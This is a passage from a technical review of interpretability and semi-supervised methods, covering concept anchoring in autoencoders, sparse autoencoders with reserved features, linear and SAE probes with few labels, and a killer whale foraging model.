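*On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) tested unsupervised methods on data in which pairs of factors are correlated. It used versions of three image collections, including the flat shapes and the computer-generated scenes, and trained 180 models on one strongly correlated version alone. The methods failed to separate the correlated factors, even though the models could still handle combinations of factors outside the training data. Labels can't be used to select a good model if none of the candidates is good,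 but a supervised term can push the training towards one.

Later methods also changed how labels are used in training. *An Improved Semi-Supervised VAE for Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) combines a label loss with label replacement, which gives the decoder a factor's true value instead of the encoder's estimate. Blau and colleagues used much the same two techniques for animal behaviour. According to the 2020 paper, there was little research on the problem, and it was unclear how much a limited number of labels could improve disentanglement.

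### Placing one concept on a chosen axis

Locatello and colleagues wanted to name every coordinate, but often only one or two concepts matter and the rest of the representation can be left unconstrained. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) tested this case in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, using a very small autoencoder for colours. It takes the amounts of red, green and blue as input and rebuilds these three numbers from a hidden vector of four or five numbers. The goal was to put the concept "red" on the first axis of that vector and then remove that concept.

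The method has four parts besides the usual reconstruction error:

- **Normalisation.** The encoder's output $z$ is divided by its length, $\hat z=z/\lVert z\rVert$, so every colour is a point on a sphere of radius 1. Only direction matters, and the dot product of two points is their cosine similarity.
- **Separation.** For all pairs in a training batch, the loss includes the average of $(\hat z_i\cdot\hat z_j)^{100}$. A pair with a similarity of 0.99 contributes 0.37, while a pair with a similarity of 0.9 contributes only 0.00003. This spreads out points that almost coincide and leaves the rest alone.
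- **Attraction.** For examples labelled "red", the loss includes $1-\hat z\cdot v$, where $v=(1,0,0,0)$ is the chosen direction. The term is zero when the example lies exactly on the red end of the first axis.
- **Repulsion.** For all examples, labelled or not, the loss can include $\max(0,\hat z\cdot v)$, which pushes points away from the red end, and $\hat z_1^2$, which pushes them away from both ends of the axis.

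Repulsion and attraction move red examples in opposite directions, so Fraser and Wielopolski changed the weights during training. They made repulsion strong at first to clear the axis, then let attraction dominate to move red into the empty space. They adjusted these schedules by hand while watching the hidden vectors develop, and found no fixed weights that worked well.

On average, 83 of the 96,064 training samples were labelled "red", plus or minus eight. That is less than 0.1%, but the samples were drawn repeatedly from a grid of only 512 colours, so each colour appeared about 188 times. Pure red alone would have received about 15 of the labels.

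The labels were also noisy, but the mistakes only affected colours near red. Pure red got the label 8% of the time it appeared, a colour halfway between red and yellow would get it about 0.8% of the time, and green never got it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the method would work with an annotator who sometimes calls green things red.

Fraser and Wielopolski then tried two ways of removing red. Suppression subtracts the red component from the hidden vector while the model runs, and can be switched off again. Ablation permanently sets the weights into and out of the first axis to zero. The table shows how much each one increased the reconstruction error:

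| Colour | Suppression, no repulsion | Ablation, no repulsion | Suppression, with repulsion | Ablation, with repulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Without repulsion, ablation damaged cyan as much as red. Cyan is the opposite of red, and attraction doesn't stop the model from using the other end of the axis for it. Suppression spared cyan, probably because the version in the paper's appendix acts only on colours at the red end.

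With repulsion, ablation removed red and left cyan intact. However, the model with repulsion also had more layers and five hidden dimensions instead of four, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra capacity.

The table also shows selected models. For each design, Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 autoencoders with different random seeds and measured how well a colour's similarity to red predicted its error after the intervention. An $R^2$ of 1 would mean that the damage depended only on similarity to red. They set aside every run that another run beat on selectivity, reconstruction and organisation of the hidden space, then displayed the most selective of the rest. Its $R^2$ for ablation was 0.98, compared with an average of $0.86\pm0.15$ over the runs. The displayed model without repulsion had an $R^2$ of 0.37. Suppression was much more consistent, at $0.95\pm0.02$.

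The average is a better guide to what someone else would get from a single run than the displayed model is. Most users couldn't pick the best run, because that requires knowing how similar every colour is to red. This takes one line of code for colours, but for a concept such as deception it would require far more labels than the 83 used in training. Fraser and Wielopolski suggest applying the method to language models by labelling whole passages automatically, and say that whether it will scale is an open question.

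### Reserving features in a sparse autoencoder

An SAE has thousands of features, so a few can be reserved for concepts chosen in advance. The labels train these features, and the rest are free to represent whatever else the activations contain. Reserving features avoids searching thousands of candidates for one that matches a concept, which is unreliable with few labels.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, tried this on GPT-2. They first trained the language model on biographies of 1,000 invented people, so that it could answer questions about six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. They then froze it and trained an SAE on the activations of one layer, with 10,000 free features and six reserved ones. The SAE learned to reconstruct the activations first, and only then did the researchers add the labels. If $c$ is the attribute that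 a question is about, the main supervised term is

$$L_{\text{align}}=-\log\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{6}e^{z_j}},$$

which is small when the right reserved feature is much more active than the other five. Another term penalises correlation between reserved and free features, to stop information about the attribute from leaking into the free ones. A third trains a small network to predict the first token of the answer from the activation of the reserved feature.

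The training questions covered 1,000 people, six attributes and two wordings, which makes 12,000 labelled questions. Nobody had to label them by hand, because the template that generates a question also determines its label. But AlignSAE's main results show what reserved features can do with thousands of labels, not with 50.

On question wordings that the SAE had not seen in training, the right feature was the most active one 91.2% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. For example, the SAE trained on "Where did this person go to college?" and was tested on "What is this person's alma mater?"

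The researchers also tested whether the features could control the model. They asked GPT-2 about one attribute of a person while adding the output direction of another attribute's feature, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to its activations. They counted a swap as successful if GPT-2 answered with the person's correct value for the other attribute. For example, when the question was about Grace Wendy Rivera's city of work, adding the "employer" direction produced "Blackstone", her employer. At the best strength, $\alpha=2$, 84.7% of swaps succeeded. (The paper's abstract gives 94.8%, which doesn't match its detailed results.) The success rate was 54% at $\alpha=1$ and 23% at $\alpha=10$, so the strength needs careful tuning.

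Removing one supervised term at a time shows that recognising an attribute and controlling it are different achievements:

| Training | Right feature on new wordings | Successful swaps, at each version's best strength |
|---|---|---|
| All terms | 91.2% | 84.7% |
| No alignment term | 16.7% | 5.3% |
| No correlation penalty | 68.9% | 4.6% |
| No answer prediction | 17.2% | 72.0% |

Without the correlation penalty, the features still recognised most attributes but had almost no control over the answers. Yang and colleagues attribute this to leakage into the free features.

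They also report that AlignSAE improved the MIG "infinitely" over an ordinary SAE, but any positive score would have done so because the ordinary SAE scored 0.000. AlignSAE scored 0.173 out of a possible 1, which means the reserved features still shared a lot of information.

A larger test used 91 relations from a real knowledge base, with at most 90 entities for each. The right feature came first on 98.7% of training questions and 75.7% of new ones. Two relations did noticeably worse, one with only four entities and the other with six. This is some evidence that the method can work with fewer examples per concept, but that a handful is too few.

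*Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reserves features of image models for concepts such as "beard" and "eyes". Each concept has a score for whether it is present in the image and a mask for where it is. A vision-language model produces the score, and a segmentation model produces the mask. The method therefore needs almost no human labels, but the two models' mistakes carry over to the reserved features.

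An encoder first learns to predict the scores and masks from the image model's activations. A decoder then learns to rebuild the activations from those predictions alone. Finally, 36 free features learn to reconstruct whatever the concepts left out. Because the concepts are trained first, the free features are less likely to duplicate them.

Ding and colleagues report three kinds of results:

- **Location.** The face concepts reconstructed activations from the face better than those from the background. The background error was 1.40 to 1.47 times the face error in three layers, compared with 0.98 to 1.02 for an earlier method without masks.
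- **Detecting tampered images.** The researchers altered images slightly to mislead the model, using one standard attack. The uncertainty of the concept scores separated altered from original images with an AUC of 0.87 to 0.97, better than six existing detectors. They describe higher uncertainty as a consistent sign of trouble, but in the earliest layers of one model on ImageNet, the altered images had lower uncertainty than the originals.
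- **Correcting errors.** When the model classified a photograph of a man as a woman, raising the scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple" often corrected it. Lowering them corrected the opposite mistake.

*Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) goes further and fixes the concept structure of the whole code in advance. The researchers decide which concepts are active in each example, so the model needs no encoder or sparsity penalty, and training only learns the decoder. They applied it to the prompts of an image generator, where they could edit one concept at a time and combine concepts in new ways. But the model has no free features, so it can't be used to discover concepts that the researchers didn't list.

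### Seed labels for cell types

Biologists already use small labelled sets with autoencoders as a matter of routine. A single-cell experiment measures the activity of thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells, and somebody then has to work out what type each cell is. scANVI is a VAE for this kind of data that learns from labelled and unlabelled cells together. scvi-tools' *Seed labeling with scANVI* demonstrates it on 42,919 immune cells of four types, using labels for only 200 of them:

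1. List a few marker genes for each type. Regulatory T cells, for example, should have high activity in FOXP3 and three other genes, and low activity in three more.
2. Score every cell by adding its standardised activity for the first list and subtracting its activity for the second.
3. Label the 50 highest-scoring cells of each type, and leave the other 42,719 unlabelled.
4. Train a VAE on all the cells without labels, then use it as the starting point for scANVI and continue training with the 200 labels.
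5. Predict the type of every cell.

The model easily separated the CD8 cells from the three types of CD4 cells. It sometimes misclassified regulatory cells as naive ones, which the tutorial calls a minor problem. The tutorial gives no accuracy figure.

The seed labels come from the same gene measurements the VAE receives, and they cover only the most typical cells of each type. Like the rule-based "descent" labels for the whales, they are fine for anchoring but would be a poor test.

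The cells came from samples already purified by type, so each cell's type was known without the marker scores. The tutorial hides these labels during training and uses them afterwards to check the predictions.

### Whether anchoring creates what it claims to find

If researchers train a feature to fire on questions about birth cities, finding that it does so is hardly a discovery. The strength of this objection depends on which network the labels changed.

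Fraser and Wielopolski changed the model itself, training the autoencoder to represent red on its first axis. This doesn't weaken their claim that the autoencoder represents red there, because that was the purpose of the training. The result doesn't show how an ordinary autoencoder would represent red, but they didn't claim that it did. Whether the axis carries anything else still needs testing, and ablation tests this directly. Ablating the axis damaged cyan, which had no labels, showing that the axis was not reserved for red.

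AlignSAE and Concept-SAE leave the original model frozen and train only the network that reads its activations. The objection is much stronger here, because the reserved features are supposed to reveal something about a model that was not trained on the labels. Suppose somebody labelled the biography questions by whether the person's surname begins with a letter from A to M. GPT-2's activations probably contain enough information about the name to train a reserved feature for this. The feature could then score well on new questions even if GPT-2 never uses that distinction. Yang and colleagues accept this point, saying that the activations contain the information about each attribute, but that the assignment of one feature to each attribute comes from their training and may not reflect how GPT-2 organises that information.

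Held-out labels show that the feature generalises, but they don't answer the objection, since the surname feature would pass that test too. A better test is to intervene on the feature in held-out inputs and see whether the frozen model produces a specific result that the SAE could not have supplied.

The swap test comes close to this. The "university" direction is the same vector for all 1,000 people, so it can't contain the name of any one person's university. If adding it makes GPT-2 name the right university out of the 341 in the data set, GPT-2 must have retrieved that fact itself. An 84.7% success rate on held-out questions is therefore good evidence that the model responds to the direction as its name suggests, though the figure is slightly inflated because the researchers report the best of 12 strengths on the same questions. The test shows that the direction can trigger the retrieval,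 but not that GPT-2 normally uses it. Showing that would require removing the direction and checking that GPT-2 can no longer answer questions about universities but can still answer questions about employers.

The beard experiment is weaker evidence. The image model has only two possible answers, so any change that makes a face look more typically male could correct the error. Nearly everyone with a beard in the decoder's training photographs was a man, so raising the beard score may add other male features to the activations. Editing a concept that is common in men but unrelated to beards would be a useful comparison.

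Reserved features can also pass the labelling test perfectly and almost entirely fail the intervention. Yang and colleagues trained an SAE with 20 reserved features on two-step questions such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" The right feature was the most active every time at both steps, but only 7.9% of swaps changed the answer to the correct alternative, compared with at most 2.7% for an ordinary SAE. A simple probe also recognised the relations almost perfectly, but its directions gave even less control than the reserved features. Yang and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 spreads the calculation over many token positions, so changing one position in one layer can't redirect it. That may be right, but the names of these 20 features describe what a classifier can read from GPT-2, and there is little evidence so far that they describe how GPT-2 finds the answer.

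## Training a classifier on the labels instead

Somebody who wants to find every court case in a million passages can label some of them and train a probe, a small classifier that reads the language model's activations. If the only aim is to detect an already defined concept, this is usually a better use of the labels than searching for an SAE feature that responds to it. But a probe doesn't show what any existing feature means, and it can't find a concept that nobody thought to label.

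### Three kinds of probe

Let $x$ be the model's activations for one text, for instance at its last token, and let $y$ be 1 if the text contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. A linear probe estimates the probability of the concept as

$$p=\sigma(w^\top x+b),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to minimise

$$-\sum_j\big[y_j\log p_j+(1-y_j)\log(1-p_j)\big]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_2^2.$$

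The penalty on large weights matters when labels are scarce. Activation vectors usually contain thousands of numbers, so an unpenalised probe can fit almost any labelling of 20 texts perfectly, even a random one. A high score on the training labels is therefore not evidence that the probe will classify new texts correctly.

A difference-of-means probe needs no fitting. If $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average activations with and without the concept, it scores a new text by $w^\top x$, with

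$$w=\mu_+-\mu_-.$$

The simple probe, $w=\mu_+-\mu_-$, treats all directions as equally noisy. A refined version uses $w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within each class. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) identifies this version with linear discriminant analysis. Suppose that the concept raises two independent activations by 1 each, but the first has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1. The simple probe weights them equally, while the refined one gives the first a ninth of the weight of the second. If the noise is Gaussian, this raises the AUC from 0.67 to 0.77.

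The third kind restricts the probe to $k$ SAE features. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, rank each feature $i$ by how far its average activation on the training texts with the concept, $\bar z_i^{+}$, lies from its average on those without it, $\bar z_i^{-}$:

$$d_i=\left|\bar z_i^{+}-\bar z_i^{-}\right|.$$

One method keeps the $k$ features with the largest $d_i$ and fits a logistic regression to them, with a penalty that pushes weights to zero. With $k=1$, this is close to naming a feature. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that the ranking can favour a feature with large activations over one that separates the classes better.

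### The test on 113 data sets

Researchers had good reason to expect SAE features to help when labels are scarce. If one feature already represents the concept, picking it out should take fewer labels than finding the right direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline made the front page, whether a named athlete plays basketball and whether a sentence is grammatical. They used activations from Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

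The researchers compared the SAE probes with five methods that used the activations directly: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one with the best AUC on validation data, and then measures its AUC on test data. The value of SAE probes is the change in test AUC when they are added to the other methods. This prevents the common mistake of trying many SAEs, reporting the one that did best on the test data, and comparing it with a single baseline.

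With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, validation chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test AUC fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder in three ways:

- They reduced the training set to as few as two examples.
- They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels at random.

SAE probes brought no average improvement in any setting. With flipped labels, validation scores were no longer a sensible basis for choosing a method, so the researchers compared logistic regression directly with a probe on 128 SAE features, and logistic regression did better on average. With very few examples, many methods had perfect validation scores. The researchers broke these ties in favour of the SAE probe, so the lack of improvement there wasn't because SAE probes were passed over.

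Peng and colleagues suggest this is because an SAE's features contain less information about a text than the activations they were computed from. The features can make a concept easier to detect, but they can't add information.

SAE features didn't make the probes more robust either. On eight test sets with altered inputs, such as translations, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 on the French test set, and it didn't fire on the French phrase.

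Some earlier studies that reported advantages for SAE probes had pooled features from every token of a text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had mostly used the last token. When they also took each feature's maximum over the text, the share of tasks on which an SAE probe won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they let the baselines use the whole text too, by adding a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, cautions that pooling doesn't explain every disagreement, because the studies also differ in their features, classifiers and baselines.

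### Have later SAEs changed the result?

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs released up to December 2024 and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) presents a newer design that learns a linear transformation of the activations along with the dictionary. This design beat existing SAEs on a standard set of 36 probing tasks. On the 113 data sets, it was only marginally better than them, and in one comparison a 2024 SAE design did better.

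Noroozi and colleagues also report that their new SAE beat the raw activations on the 36 tasks, but their probes on raw activations used at most 32 of the 2,304 numbers in each vector, which made them much weaker than an ordinary linear probe. The comparison shows that the new SAE packs more information into a few features, which is useful if somebody has to read them. It is not enough to support their claim that improved SAEs have addressed the earlier objections.

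Small differences between SAEs are also hard to measure. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found the 113-task test the most reliable of six measures of SAE quality. Repeating the test on the same SAE changed the accuracy very little. But when Chanin compared four variants of one design, using probes on 16 features, a different variant scored highest in each of three training runs.

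The gap between SAEs and probes persists on artificial activations built from known features. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), linear probes detected those features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. The probes had labels for two million activations, so this doesn't test what happens with 20 labelled activations. But it does show that SAEs can miss concepts that are single directions.

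A linear probe that is perfect on familiar combinations of concepts can fail on new ones, because a model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, which makes the concepts interfere with one another. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) demonstrates this on artificial data. SAEs failed there too, mainly because their learned directions were wrong. With the true directions, an algorithm that searches for the best sparse code separately for each input recovered the concepts almost perfectly. On real activations from Pythia-70M, a very small model, the same approach with a learned dictionary beat probes on the raw activations. For the larger Gemma-2-2B, the paper claims only that the approach beat standard SAEs.

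### Training with one to ten positive examples

Concepts worth monitoring are often rare, so there may be five positive examples and thousands of negative ones. One could discard most of the negatives to balance the classes, but they contain useful information. For a difference-of-means probe, the sampling variance of $w$ along any direction is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1{n_+}+\frac1{n_-}\right),$$

if activations vary equally in both classes. With five examples of each it is $0.4\sigma^2$. With five positives and 1,750 negatives it is about $0.2\sigma^2$, the same as with ten of each. So for this probe, unlimited negatives are worth about as much as doubling a balanced set. They also help to estimate $\Sigma$.

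Tyagi and Heimersheim tested other probes, including linear, attention-based and SAE ones, in a paper first presented at a 2025 workshop. They trained some to detect spam emails from Gemma-2-9B's activations and others to detect dishonest answers from Llama-3.3-70B's. The full training sets had 1,750 negatives for spam and 340 for honesty. For the linear and SAE probes, they weighted the two classes equally, so with five spam emails in the training set, each counted as much as 350 ordinary ones. The table shows how much the extra negatives changed the five best probes' results compared with balanced training. Recall is measured at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of negatives.

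| Test | AUC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Honesty | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The extra negatives mattered most when positives were scarcest. They didn't clearly help on text messages, perhaps because thousands of ordinary emails mostly train a probe to recognize ordinary emails.

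Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked GPT-4o-mini to write new spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 for the five best probes, about as much as doubling the real examples. Multiplying the positives by 10 or 20 made results worse, especially when there were very few real emails to start from, although SAE probes kept improving. Some of the generated emails were nearly copies of one another, so the probes may have learned the generator's style.

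These results are encouraging, but the tasks were easy. For the spam test, the researchers kept only emails that Gemma had already classified correctly when prompted, so prompting alone would have scored 100%. Removing the misclassified emails was reasonable because the aim was to read information already in the model, but a subtle or unfamiliar concept could need many more examples. The researchers also identified the five best probes by their AUC, which someone with only three positive examples couldn't do. Half of every test set was positive, so the scores don't show how many alarms would be correct when the concept is rare.

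### Concepts nobody thought to label

All of these comparisons test which method best detects a given concept. Peng and colleagues argue that this is the wrong test of SAEs, because their strength is finding concepts that the researcher couldn't have specified in advance. A probe can't be trained until someone has labelled examples of a concept, while an SAE supplies a list of candidate concepts.

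In one study, researchers investigated what makes people click on a news headline. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of headlines, selected the features that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain subject get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, including asking a language model directly, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

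An unreliable feature does less harm when it is used to suggest a hypothesis than when it is used as a detector. Once somebody has a hypothesis, they can label headlines for the concept itself and check whether it predicts clicks. They no longer need the feature, so it doesn't matter if it missed a third of the relevant headlines.

Inspecting individual features can also reveal problems in a labelled set. In one task, Kantamneni and colleagues tried to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's. A single feature achieved an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. Another feature separated the classes almost perfectly on four tasks, three of them about news topics, apparently because texts in the two classes differed in length. A probe trained on those labels could score just as well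 without detecting the topic.

The case for features is weaker than these examples suggest, because the researchers also found the punctuation problem with logistic regression. When they ran that classifier on millions of tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. However, they ran this check after they had already found the problem using the feature. They also note that a classifier gives a single direction, while an SAE can separate several cues.

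A third case involved sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One feature did not match many of the labels, and it was often the label that was wrong. For example, "He will can go" was labelled "grammatical". A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of 1,000 labels. On the sentences with apparently wrong labels, the feature did considerably better than logistic regression trained on such labels. But the two had about the same accuracy on all the held-out sentences, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. The feature is good for finding suspicious labels, but it is no better than logistic regression as a grammar checker.

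Peng and colleagues derived their distinction between known and unknown concepts from existing results, so those results can't also serve as a test of it. They also acknowledge that SAEs have had some success with known concepts. Still, the distinction is sensible practical advice and fits the evidence from probing well.

### Why a good probe doesn't name a feature

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that predicts the labels, but that information may be spread over many features. For example, a probe can add up several narrow features that each cover part of "mathematics", even though "mathematics" would be the wrong name for any one of them.

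*Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary* (Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared linear probes with single SAE features in the protein-structure model Boltz-1. A linear probe detected strands, which are stretched-out sections of a protein chain, with an F1 of 0.82, while the best single SAE feature reached 0.51. For helices, the scores were 0.85 and 0.73. A probe on all the SAE features together recovered about 97% of the ordinary probe's performance, so the SAE had kept the information but spread it across several features.

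Even the probe's own direction may not be one the model uses. When Jedryszek and colleagues added the helix direction to the activations, the share of helix in the predicted structures rose by 3.9 percentage points more than with a random direction. Adding the strand direction at the same strength raised the share of strand by no more than 0.3 points at any of 13 layers, although the strand probe had an F1 of 0.78 on the same proteins. They suspect that Boltz-1 builds strands from a separate representation of pairs of positions, which they didn't edit.

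Restricting a probe to SAE features doesn't solve the problem, because in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, probes on partly random SAEs did nearly as well as probes on fully trained SAEs.

Comparing a feature with a probe trained on the same labels helps show how well the feature's name fits. If the best feature has an F1 of 0.51 and the probe reaches 0.82, the feature captures only part of what the model represents about the concept. With very few labels, the probe may do badly just because it has too little training data, so the comparison can mislead.

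### Choosing between naming, anchoring and probing

- To detect a known concept in new inputs, train a linear probe. Keep all the negatives, add at most a few synthetic positives for each real one, and test only on real examples. Compare the result with simply asking a language model.
- To find out what an existing state or feature represents, name it and test the name. A probe can't replace this step.
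- To make a particular state or feature carry the concept, so that somebody can edit it or remove it, anchor it during training. Then intervene on it, because accurate detection doesn't guarantee control.
- For sequences, try both an anchored HMM and a classifier that sees neighbouring observations, because the whale and fly studies favoured different methods.
- If the concept is still unknown, search the features for candidates. Once one looks promising, define it in words and label fresh examples, and then train a probe if the concept needs detecting at scale.

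## Rare states and states missing from the labelled set

A hundred labels may be plenty for a state that covers a third of the data and almost useless for one that covers a thousandth. When an analyst can't confirm a name for something rare, there are at least four possible reasons:

- The model has the state or feature, but the labelled set contains too few positive examples to test its name.
- The model never learned a feature for the concept.
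- The condition occurs in the data, but no labelled example contains it.
- Nobody has a name for the condition, so nobody has looked for it.

Labelling more randomly chosen examples helps if positives are scarce, and will eventually turn up a condition that the labelled set lacks. It can't add a feature to a dictionary, and annotators can flag a condition that has no name yet only if they are allowed to answer "none of these".

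### One case in a thousand

Suppose a concept is present in 1 of every 1,000 examples, and a detector has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Among 100,000 examples there are 100 true cases, and the detector finds 90 of them. It also fires on 1% of the 99,900 other examples, which makes 999 false alarms. Its precision is

$$\frac{90}{90+999}\approx 8\%.$$

The detector may still be useful, because a person can check 1,089 alarms much faster than 100,000 examples. But the concept is a bad name for it, since 92% of its alarms are for something else. The AUC doesn't reveal this problem, because it is still 0.945 when the detector's output is scored as a simple yes or no.

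A precision of 50% would require a specificity of 99.91%, and a precision of 90% would require 99.99%. By the rule of three, confirming a specificity of 99.99% takes about 30,000 negative examples with no false alarms.

Positive examples are just as hard to find. Finding ten takes 10,000 random labels on average, and 46% of samples that size will contain fewer than ten. A 95% chance of finding at least ten requires about 15,700 labels.

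A small labelled set may contain no examples of a rare concept. If the concept occurs in 1 of every 1,000 cases, the chance that $n$ random labels include no example of it is $0.999^n$, which is 37% for 1,000 labels and 5% for 3,000. The chance is 90% for 106 labels, the number of labelled dives in the whale study.

These figures assume independent labels, but rare behaviour often comes in clusters. If only one whale in 20 ever shows a behaviour, a study of ten whales has a 60% chance of including none that do, however many dives are labelled.

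### When wrong labels outnumber true cases

Suppose someone labels 10,000 examples, of which ten are true cases, and wrongly marks 1% of the rest as positive. The labelled set then has about 110 positives, 100 of them mistakes, so the concept appears 11 times as common as it is.

The effect on matching is worse. Say the concept is purple plumage, and all 100 mistakes are glossy black birds that look purple in sunlight. Three features would get these scores:

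| The feature fires on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 purple birds | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| The 100 glossy black birds | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| All 110 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A perfect detector of purple plumage ranks last, and a feature that also fires on black birds gets the name "purple plumage". Held-out labels from the same annotators would support the same choice.

A second annotator who checks only the 110 marked positives would remove nearly all careless mistakes, but not a confusion that both annotators share. Finding a shared confusion requires examining the birds in a different way, for example by looking up their species.

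### Seven dives with a fish

The killer whale study includes a test with very few positives. In their six-state model, Sidrow and colleagues took 130 dives deeper than 30 metres and divided them into 15,821 windows of two seconds. For each window they measured the change in depth, how much the whale's heading varied, and its peak jerk, which is how abruptly its acceleration changed. They had labels for 156 windows, just under 1%:

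| State | Labelled windows |
|---|---|
| Descent | 130 |
| Bottom | 0 |
| Chase | 0 |
| Capture | 5 |
| Ascent with a fish | 2 |
| Ascent without a fish | 19 |

The two "ascent with a fish" labels come from dives in which the first crunching sound occurred during the ascent. The researchers couldn't tell exactly when the whale had caught the fish, so they labelled the last window of the dive. The 19 "ascent without a fish" labels come from dives that the camera recorded from start to finish, with no sight or sound of prey.

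To test the model, they asked whether it could tell the seven dives with a catch from the 19 without one. They split these 26 dives into four folds, hid the labels in one fold at a time, and calculated the probability that each dive ended in "capture" or "ascent with a fish". They compared this with an older method, which calculates three measures of jerk, roll and turning for each dive. That method predicts a catch if all three exceed the lowest values seen in confirmed catches. As before, $\alpha$ is the weight of an unlabelled observation:

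| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Older method | 0.79 |
| HMM, $\alpha=0.0001$ | 0.90 |
| HMM, $\alpha=0.01$ | 1.00 |
| HMM, $\alpha=1$ | 0.96 |

A model that ordered the dives at random would get a perfect score about once in 40,000 tries, so the score is very unlikely to be luck. But it is weak evidence that the model is nearly perfect, or that $\alpha=0.01$ is better than $\alpha=1$.

Each fold had only one or two dives with a catch and about five without. Since the researchers calculated AUC within each fold, the score depends on roughly 34 comparisons between a dive with a catch and one without. The difference between 0.96 and 1.00 is probably one or two pairs ranked in the wrong order.

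The researchers also tried five values of $\alpha$ and chose the best using the same folds on which they reported its score. Suppose each successful dive had an 80% chance of ranking above every unsuccessful dive in its fold. A single setting would then get a perfect score 21% of the time ($0.8^7$), and the best of five independent settings would get one 69% of the time. The real settings shared the same dives, so their figure would lie between the two.

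The best-scoring value, 0.01, is almost exactly the ratio of labelled to unlabelled windows. Sidrow and colleagues recommend trying this ratio anyway, so they didn't find the value through a wide search. But the folds separated dives rather than whales, as in the model of dive types, so the score is weak evidence of how well the method would work on new whales.

The differences between the fitted models show how much depends on the five "capture" windows, which total ten seconds of data. With $\alpha=0.0001$, all the unlabelled windows together weigh less than two labelled ones. The capture state then required a lot of turning, with little variation between windows, and the model gave one real catch a probability of only 0.069. With $\alpha=1$, the capture state required much less turning, and the model detected catches in dives that had none. It gave one unsuccessful dive a catch probability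 of 1, compared with 0.414 at $\alpha=0.01$.

The researchers counted a catch on every unlabelled dive with a probability above 50%, which gave 43 catches on 104 dives. A perfect AUC doesn't show that 50% is the right threshold. Even if the model had put all 19 labelled unsuccessful dives below it, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 18%. If 70 of the 104 dives were unsuccessful, that rate would add about a dozen false catches.

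From these counts, Sidrow and colleagues estimate that northern whales caught about two fish per hour of foraging and southern whales about one. The southern figure is based on six estimated catches by two whales, a sample the researchers describe as small. But the difference agrees with an earlier and larger study, and that agreement is better evidence for it than the AUC.

### Names that no label supports

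The "bottom" and "chase" states had no labels. Their names come from which transitions the model allows between states. A descent can lead to "bottom" but not directly to "chase", and only "chase" can lead to "capture". The whale can switch freely between "bottom" and "chase".

Biologists expect a chase to involve more turning and more abrupt movement than the rest of the time at the bottom. With $\alpha$ at 0.01 or below, the "chase" and "bottom" states looked much the same. With $\alpha=1$ they were clearly different, but contrary to what biologists expect, "bottom" had the higher average jerk and the more variable heading.

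Sidrow and colleagues suspect that the lack of labels is partly to blame, since it leaves the model little information for telling the states apart. The rule that a capture must follow a chase adds little because captures are rare. With a large $\alpha$, the unlabelled windows lead the model to separate the two states by whatever difference best fits the data, and nothing ensures that the more active state is the one named "chase".

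The high AUC for catches is not a test of either state's name, although it would seem to support choosing the model with $\alpha=1$. A reader who saw only the fitted distributions might well prefer that model too, because its states are more distinct. Until somebody has labelled a few windows of each state, "bottom-phase state A" and "bottom-phase state B" would be safer names. If the names must be descriptive, they can refer to the measurements, such as "more turning" and "less turning".

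### Concepts that never got a feature

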